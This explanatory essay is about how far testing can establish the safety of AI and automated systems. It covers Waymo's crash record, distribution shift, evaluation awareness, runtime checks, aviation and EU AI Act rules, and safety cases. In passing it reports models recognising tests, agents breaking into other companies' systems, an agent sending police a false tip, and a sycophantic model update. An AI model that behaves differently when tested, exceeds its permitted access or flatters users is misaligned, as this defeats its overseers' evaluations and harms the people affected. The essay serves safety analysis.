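Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not test-drive cars enough before release to demonstrate their safety with respect to deaths. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven close to the distance required by carrying paying passengers. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March, and the company's safety page lists 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million in early July.

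Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

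Chance can't explain differences this large. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires it to file with the regulator, and it publishes the data for others to check. Its method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by its own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The most questionable step is raising the human injury figures to allow for crashes that people never report to the police, about 32% of the total. Without this adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison covers only surface streets in places with little snow, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. So it shows that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers they share those streets with, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver or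 would cope with a snowy winter.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, because it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars, if only as safe as that, would still have a 5% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of no more than one. If the cars reduce deaths by 80%, they will probably need about 580 million miles to show it. Human drivers would have about 6.3 deaths over that distance, and Waymo would have an 87% chance of two or fewer, which is few enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

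Deaths may not have fallen as much as serious injuries, though there are some reasons to think they have. Waymo's cars don't speed, and alcohol and phones don't affect how they drive. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the reduction varies a great deal between types of crash. Injury crashes at intersections are down by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%. Driverless cars may also have rare faults that human drivers don't, which simulations of human crashes would not reveal.

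Anyone counting deaths must also decide which ones to include. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A company that counted only the deaths its cars caused might leave this one out. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. This is sensible because the figures for human drivers do too, and because it removes the temptation to explain failures away.

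### When use differs from the tests

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, that each is independent of the others, and that the system does not change. Waymo carried real passengers, so most of its miles resemble real use, at least in the places where it already operates. A developer testing a system before release has to guess what real use will be like.

A modest error in that guess can matter a lot. Suppose a lending model makes a serious mistake on one in 10,000 ordinary applications and on one in 50 unusual ones, such as those from people with several small jobs. If 1% of the test cases are unusual, the model's overall rate in the test is about three in 10,000, and it has a 41% chance of getting through all 2,995 applications without a serious mistake. If a recession then raises the share of unusual applications to 20%, the same model's rate rises to about four in 1,000,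 which is four times the level the bank thought it had ruled out.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Littlewood and Strigini warned about it long before learned models were common, writing that a product's reliability depends on its environment and that nobody knew how to measure it in one environment and predict it in another. Bridge engineers can test a design under a heavier load than it will ever carry and safely assume that it will bear a lighter one. Software has no general equivalent of load. For example, an application with ten unusual features is not necessarily harder for a model than one with a single unusual feature.

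More tests do not help if they come from the wrong population. The bank could test the model on three million applications from a good year and become very confident about how it performs in good years. It would learn more by testing unusual applicants and measuring the model's error rate on them separately. It could then work out how the overall error rate would change if their share rose, although only for the kinds of unusual applicant it had thought of.

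### Repeated tries and close variants

A test of 3,000 questions may contain far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If it consists of 300 questions, each worded in ten ways, and a model always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test has only 300 independent trials. A perfect score would then rule out error rates above one in 100, rather than above one in 1,000.

A language model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time, because software usually picks its tokens partly at random. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, report how often a model is right on a single try.

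In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy. They built the 544 questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The best five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a question counted as solved only if the model was right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

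If a model failed the same 3% of questions every time, its score would stay at 97% however often the researchers asked. If it had an independent 3% chance of failing each question on each try, it would answer only 86% of questions correctly five times in a row. Given the drop in their scores, the real models must fall between these two cases, making some of their mistakes on different questions each time. A model's score on a single run therefore includes questions that it will sometimes get wrong.

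This difference determines how far a bank can trust a test case that the agent has passed. If the agent failed predictably on one type of application, the bank could send that type to a loan officer. With scattered failures, the bank wouldn't know which applications to send. The 86% is not an error rate for everyday use, though, because Kelly and colleagues built their questions from known failures, and 73% of the wrong answers came from problems in interpreting images. The exam is also too small to establish a very low error rate. Even if a model answered all 544 questions correctly, the 3/p rule would show only that its error rate on such questions was probably below about one in 180.

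### Updates and repairs

Every change to a system weakens the evidence from earlier tests. In the worst case, the count of clean trials restarts from zero, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired system for a long time without failure. They mention that the Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service a year until 15 January 1990. On that day, a fault in a recent software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

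Engineers can often replace one part of a traditional system and test that part separately. Retraining a neural network may change any of its parameters, so a developer who corrects its behaviour in one situation cannot assume that its behaviour will stay the same in all others. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model with hundreds of millions of users, excessively flattering.

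Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many releases of its software. The company combines them because each release alone has too few miles to analyse, and studies of other safety equipment also combine versions. The combined figure is a fair measure of how safe the service has been, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. If one release covered 20 million miles without a death before being replaced, that record alone would be consistent with a death rate 14 times that of human drivers. Waymo assesses each release before using it, so trusting a new release means trusting that assessment. The good record of earlier releases is a reason to do so.

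Waymo's experience with school buses shows why the distinction matters. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and some Waymo cars had driven past. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the company told the American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that it had finished updating every affected car on 17 November 2025. A year later the NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the update.

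The inquiry does not establish that the repair failed, because Waymo's mileage was growing quickly and a repair that worked on most occasions could still be followed by more incidents than before. The regulator has withheld the total, and Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March. The same fleet had an excellent injury record throughout, so a system can be much safer than people on average and still keep making a mistake that few people make.

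### Adversaries and test recognition

Random tests estimate how often a system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. Say one application in ten million contains wording that makes the lending agent overlook missing proof of income. A test with 2,995 random applications has a 0.03% chance of including one. But a fraudster can try variations until one works, then use it a thousand times and sell it to others. The failure rate estimated from random tests then no longer predicts how often the agent will fail in use.

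Companies pay people to attack their systems before release. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not measure how often a system will fail. If the attacks fail, a bank using the system knows only that these people did not break it in the time they had. A cap on daily lending protects the bank better.

Tests can also mislead when the system behaves differently during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and turned up its pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the difference. Researchers discovered it by measuring exhaust from cars in ordinary traffic.

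With a learned model, nobody has to write such software. Test questions often look artificial, and a model that has learned to pick up on context may respond to that as it does to anything else in its input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a system card, a document on its safety testing. Passages from the card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) report more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

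Recognising a test does not imply behaving differently in it. But developers cannot rule that out by looking at the results, and the possibility changes the arithmetic. If a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the rest are informative, and the number of clean trials needed becomes

n ≈ 3 / (p(1 − r))

A developer would need about 300,000 trials to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 in a model that recognises 99% of its tests, compared with 3,000 for a model that recognises none. If the model recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. Nobody knows what share of its tests any real model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without any sign of it in the output.

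Developers can lower r by building tests from records of real use, but a model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Claude broke into other organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic had told it were simulated. A model that has met many artificial tests may also make this mistake.

### What observation after release adds

Many of these difficulties shrink once people are using a system, because the inputs are real and far more numerous, and there is no test for the model to recognise. If an assistant holds 100 million conversations a day and fails badly in one out of ten million, a test with 3,000 conversations will almost certainly miss the fault, while users will encounter it about ten times on the first day.

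Releasing a system also reveals situations that nobody thought to test. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The regulator opened its original investigation of the school-bus problem after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus.

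Anyone nearby could see both faults. Many failures of AI systems, such as wrongly refusing someone a loan, are not visible in this way, so how much assurance a clean record after release gives depends on how often people notice failures. If users report one serious failure in 100, then 300 million conversations without a report give as much assurance as three million checked conversations without a failure. By the 3/p rule, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a million, or 100 unnoticed failures a day.

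Monitoring AI systems may also become harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models, the most capable ones, are moving in this direction.

The other drawback is that the evidence comes from failures that affect real people. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot schemes, in which a small fleet operates before a large one, and rules that regulators revise as results come in. The larger the fleet, the more harm a bad system can do before anyone reacts. If a driverless car were ten times as deadly as a human driver, the first death would come after about nine million miles on average. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would take five months to drive that far, and a fleet driving four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's current pace, would take a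 little over two weeks. The large fleet would reveal the problem sooner, but if the company then took a month to withdraw its cars, about two more people would die. With the small fleet, there would be a one in five chance of one more death in that month.

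## How safety-critical industries accept AI they cannot fully verify

A driverless-taxi company can start with a small fleet, because one badly driven car can kill only a few people. A faulty controller in an airliner or a chemical plant could kill hundreds, so regulators and owners want good evidence that it is safe before anyone switches it on. For hand-written software, much of that evidence depends on engineers being able to say what each part is for, which they cannot do for a learned model. Some industries therefore keep learned models away from dangerous decisions, while others are working out what could replace the missing evidence.

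### Industrial control

Operational technology is the computer equipment that senses and moves physical things, such as the controllers that open valves in a water-treatment works. Where a failure could hurt people, engineers commonly follow an international standard, IEC 61508, and add a separate safety system that can, for example, shut a valve when the pressure gets too high. They have to show an assessor independent of the designers how rarely this system will fail when needed. At the third of the standard's four safety levels, the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

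In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on using AI throughout such plants. Because the advice is voluntary, owners decide what evidence is enough, and nobody checks it unless some other rule requires a check. The agencies describe a plant using the Purdue model, which runs from devices in the field to the company's offices.

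| Level | What it contains | Where the agencies expect AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | None, but the devices supply training data |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operators' screens | Predictive models that give early warning of faults |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Predictive models that forecast maintenance, and systems that advise operators |
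| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse data from the plant |

A predictive model at Level 2 might output only the probability that a pump will fail, so engineers can decide in advance how to respond to each value. A language model can output almost anything, and its output may differ when the same question is repeated and is sometimes made up. The agencies conclude that such models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. They also prefer the plant to send data out to AI systems without giving those systems a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI does not also gain access to the valves.

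The agencies treat opacity as a practical problem because engineers who can't tell why a model gave a bad output take longer to find the fault and get the plant running again, and auditors have less to examine. The agencies suggest using interpretable models where possible, but consider it an open question whether existing tools for explaining opaque models are good enough for industrial use.

Like Bainbridge in 1983, they also warn that operators may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They recommend training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as voltage and vibration readings or what they see and hear. The call workers in Allegheny County had such separate evidence when they overrode faulty risk scores.

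Another recommendation is to compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a utility has 1,000 generators, two of which will fail in the next month. A model that catches both but wrongly flags 2% of the others will raise about 22 alarms, 20 of them false. Staff who investigate a few of these and find nothing may start to ignore the rest.

The advice on human oversight is harder to follow. The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, but they acknowledge that a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it and can intervene. Their advice on failsafes deals with this better. They advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. A plant that can do this can stop using the AI with little disruption, unlike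 a bank that no longer has loan officers.

### Aviation

Regulators accept aircraft software largely based on how engineers developed it, because nobody can test it for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. DO-178C, the standard most manufacturers follow, requires traceability, which means engineers must document which code implements each requirement and which tests check that code.

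Suppose an airliner must warn its pilots before the wings lose lift. The requirement might be to sound an alarm when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeds 14°. Engineers divide this into detailed requirements, such as averaging the last three sensor readings, and a programmer writes code for each one, for instance:

if average > 14 then sound the alarm

Testers base their tests on the requirements, for example by trying 13.9° and 14.1°, and record which parts of the code run. If some code never runs, either the tests have a gap or the code does something nobody asked for. A review like this would have drawn attention to Power Peg, the disused function in Knight Capital's order router. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the checking. The aviation authority then examines the manufacturer's plans and records, and inspects samples of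 the work.

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) says that manufacturers want to use learned models for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily do or does less efficiently, such as seeing in poor visibility. If a neural network finds the runway in camera images, engineers can trace a requirement as far as the program that runs the network, but that program only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. What the network recognises as a runway depends on its parameters, and nobody can identify which parameters carry out a given requirement. Engineers cannot write the detailed requirements either, because they have no definition of a runway in terms of pixels.

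Recording which code runs during a test does not help verify a neural network, because a single photograph of any subject makes almost every line of the program run. A manufacturer could report nearly complete coverage after one test and know nothing about how the network handles runways.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the engineering society SAE, reviews existing standards to identify why they "cannot be reliably used" for AI in safety-critical aircraft systems. SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body, have had a joint committee working on a replacement since 2019. *WG-114*, the web page of the committee's European half, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. But the runway network can give the same answer to the same image every time once training has fixed its parameters. The main difficulty is that engineers still cannot trace its behaviour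 back to requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill the gap with learning assurance, which is evidence about the data and the training. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explains that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and process that produced it. A manufacturer would first state the conditions in which the network will work, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. It would then show that its images represent those conditions, that the network performs well on images outside its training data, and that small disturbances do not disrupt its performance. After approval, somebody would have to monitor the network for declining performance and for changes in the data it receives.

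It is hard to show that images represent the conditions. If ten things about an approach can vary, such as the weather, the sun's position and the runway's markings, and each has five possible values, there are about 9.8 million combinations. The manufacturer cannot photograph them all, so it needs reasons to believe that the network will also work in combinations that the images leave out. DO-178C does not produce a failure rate either, but it gives engineers a reason for each line of code, whereas learning assurance mostly gives them good results on a sample.

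EASA insists that AI must not lower safety expectations. Learning assurance therefore seems best suited to a network whose mistakes a pilot or another instrument can catch. EASA's four levels of AI show how far the agency might eventually go. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists people, and at Level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

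None of this was in force in early December 2026. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, the first of two stages, in November 2025 and allowed three months for comments, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) issued draft guidance in June 2026 on reinforcement learning and on Level 3, which includes operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August. The joint committee's standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) is also still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, and EUROCAE is now aiming for 31 December. Meanwhile, a manufacturer with a learned model would have to agree on suitable evidence with its regulator case by case.

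Under EASA's approach, engineers may not need to qualify an AI tool that helps people design or maintain aircraft if they fully and independently verify everything it produces. An AI system could write an aircraft's stall-warning code, for example, because DO-178C would still require engineers to trace and test it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries. It bans some practices and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness.

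Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, accuracy and known risks. The maker must also describe how the system can help explain its output, but only "where applicable". A bank could comply while using a neural network whose mechanism nobody understands, because the duty is mainly to disclose useful facts about the system.

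Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. This covers most of what control requires, but not whether a bank that uses the system can still lend after stopping it.

The maker must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on makers does not adequately address the design and context that cause this bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

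Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults. It sets no number comparable to one failure in 1,000 demands. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards should make the provisions more precise, but the standards are late.

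The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing missing standards and national authorities that member states had not yet set up. It also moved machinery to separate rules, which the Commission must write so that they give a consistent level of protection. When the duties start and who checks a system now depend on the kind of system.

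| System | Who checks it before use | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores loan applicants | Its maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition | Its maker, or an outside body if the maker has not fully applied recognised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that acts as a safety component in a lift | Whoever assesses the lift under product law | 2 August 2028 |
| AI that keeps a warehouse robot from hitting people | Whoever assesses the robot under machinery law | 2 August 2028, under the new machinery rules |
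| AI in an aircraft | The aviation authority | When aviation rules take effect |

Under Article 43, makers of lending software assess their own systems without outside review. This is a far weaker check than in aviation, where the authority examines the evidence before an aircraft carries passengers. Lending software on the market before December 2027 is also exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. If a system keeps learning in use, its maker does not need a new assessment for changes the maker planned and documented at the start. Such a plan can describe how training will proceed, but developers cannot foresee everything that retraining will do to a neural network.

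The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only shortens a warehouse robot's route is not one just because it is inside the robot. But *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that software still counts if its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical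 discussions with companies.

The first serious test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into the systems of four other companies. Formal investigations could begin in December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts the companies' tests outside the Act (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If they are right, the Commission's powers will be weakest during testing, when a company knows least about what its model will do.

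### A verified check around an unverified controller

Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Engineers have developed this idea into runtime assurance, which places a simple, verified safeguard around a component they cannot verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

A waterworks might want to save chlorine by using a neural network to predict how much its drinking water will need. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive and too much is harmful, so the waterworks sets a safe range of 0.5 to 3 milligrams per litre. The network can read the sensors but has no direct connection to the valve that adds the chlorine.

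Every second, the network proposes a rate of d milligrams of chlorine per second. A small written program, the check, reads the water flow, q litres per second, and calculates d/q. The flow meter may be wrong by up to 5%, and the valve may deliver up to 5% more or less than its setting. The true concentration could therefore be as high as 1.05d/0.95q or as low as 0.95d/1.05q. To keep both figures within the safe range, the check accepts the proposal only if

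0.56 ≤ d/q ≤ 2.71

If the proposal fails this test, or none arrives in time, a fallback sets d = q, which gives about 1 milligram per litre. At a flow of 200 litres per second, the check accepts a proposal of 300 because that gives 1.5 milligrams per litre. It rejects a proposal of 900, which would give 4.5, and the fallback sets the valve to 200.

Engineers can now prove that the concentration stays within the safe range, because each second the valve follows either a proposal that passed the check or the fallback, and both are safe. The proof covers every proposal the network could make and doesn't depend on the network's parameters or training, so engineers can retrain it every week without redoing the proof.

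The proof holds only if the flow meter is accurate. If the meter sticks at 200 while the real flow drops to 50, the fallback will add four milligrams per litre, which is above the limit. The check won't detect the error, because it uses the same meter. A separate chlorine sensor further down the pipe could then shut the valve. The design also doesn't ensure that the network performs well. A bad network could stay at 2.7 milligrams per litre all year, which would be wasteful but safe.

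Machines that cannot stop instantly need a check that acts earlier. The warehouse robot's fallback is to brake, so its check has to intervene while a person is still 3.42 metres away.

The waterworks can also still run without AI, by falling back on a simple rule of the kind it could have used before it bought the network. The rule takes over regularly if the network makes many bad proposals, so if it takes over unusually often, engineers learn that something is wrong before the network does any harm.

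### Why an office agent has no equivalent

Suppose a company has an agent answer customers' emails, update records and pass on complaints. A runtime check would have to determine whether each email is safe before the agent sends it. Nobody can reduce that to checking whether a number falls within a fixed range, because a sentence that helps one customer may mislead another.

The company could write a list of forbidden actions, but it would have to think of them all. Anthropic's list for Claude left out filling in forms, which is how Claude came to send the Philadelphia police a false tip.

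The company could also use a second learned model to judge the emails, but that check would itself be unverified. If the agent sends 2,000 emails a day and ten are harmful, a model that catches 95% of the harmful ones will still let one through every two days on average. If it also wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones, staff will have about 50 stopped emails a day to review. This may be worth doing, but it gives the company an estimate instead of a proof, and the estimate is only as reliable as the tests used to produce it.

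An email agent also has no fallback that is always safe. One milligram per litre is safe whatever the network was about to do, but the safe response to an email depends on its contents. If the agent stops, it may leave a customer's report of a stolen card unanswered. Handing the email to a person works only if somebody is available in time. Harm can also build up over several actions. For example, five emails might each reveal one harmless detail about a customer but together reveal who she is.

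Parts of office work do have safe ranges. A company can cap refunds, give the agent read-only access to records, and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so staff can recall them. Engineers can verify these limits as they would the check on the valve. The limits protect the company from some kinds of harm, but they don't establish that the agent will do the work safely.

### Safety cases

When no single proof or test is enough, engineers can combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, they might claim that the chlorine will stay within the safe range because the valve always follows either an accepted proposal or the fallback. Their evidence would include the proof and records showing that the meter and valve are accurate to within 5%.

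Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The company that runs an installation writes the case, and a regulator must accept it before work begins. This arrangement suits new technology because the regulator does not have to prescribe a design. But it depends on somebody critically examining each step.

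Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer emails and claims that fewer than ten a year will disclose customers' data to outsiders. Its safety case might go like this:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent will answer 50,000 emails a year that involve customers' data | Last year's records |
| It will disclose data in fewer than one in 1,000 of them, or 50 a year | No disclosures in a test of 3,000 emails |
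| A filter will stop 90% of the disclosures | Staff planted 500 disclosures in outgoing emails, and the filter stopped 450 |
| Fewer than five disclosures a year will get through | 10% of 50 |

The arithmetic is correct, and the result is comfortably below ten, but the step about the filter is weak. Staff planted disclosures they could think of, mostly names and account numbers, which a filter can easily find. The agent might disclose data in other ways, such as by mentioning "the gentleman on Mill Lane who missed his March payment". If the filter stops only 20% of the agent's own disclosures, up to 40 a year will get through.

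The bank cannot easily fix this step. To measure how well the filter stops the agent's disclosures, it needs some of those disclosures, and the agent made none in 3,000 emails. Staff could send the agent deceptive emails to provoke disclosures, but those might differ from accidental ones. It would be safer to let the agent write only to addresses inside the bank and have employees send the replies. Engineers could verify that restriction, but the bank would save less time than it hoped.

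Researchers have also proposed safety cases for the most capable AI systems. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes several kinds of argument that developers could make. The simplest is that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, which developers can support by testing its capabilities. That argument no longer holds once models become capable enough. Developers must then argue that their safeguards are strong enough or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm, and both claims are much harder to support with tests.

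A safety case can also make people overconfident. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. This was partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to encourage the people writing them to look for dangers.
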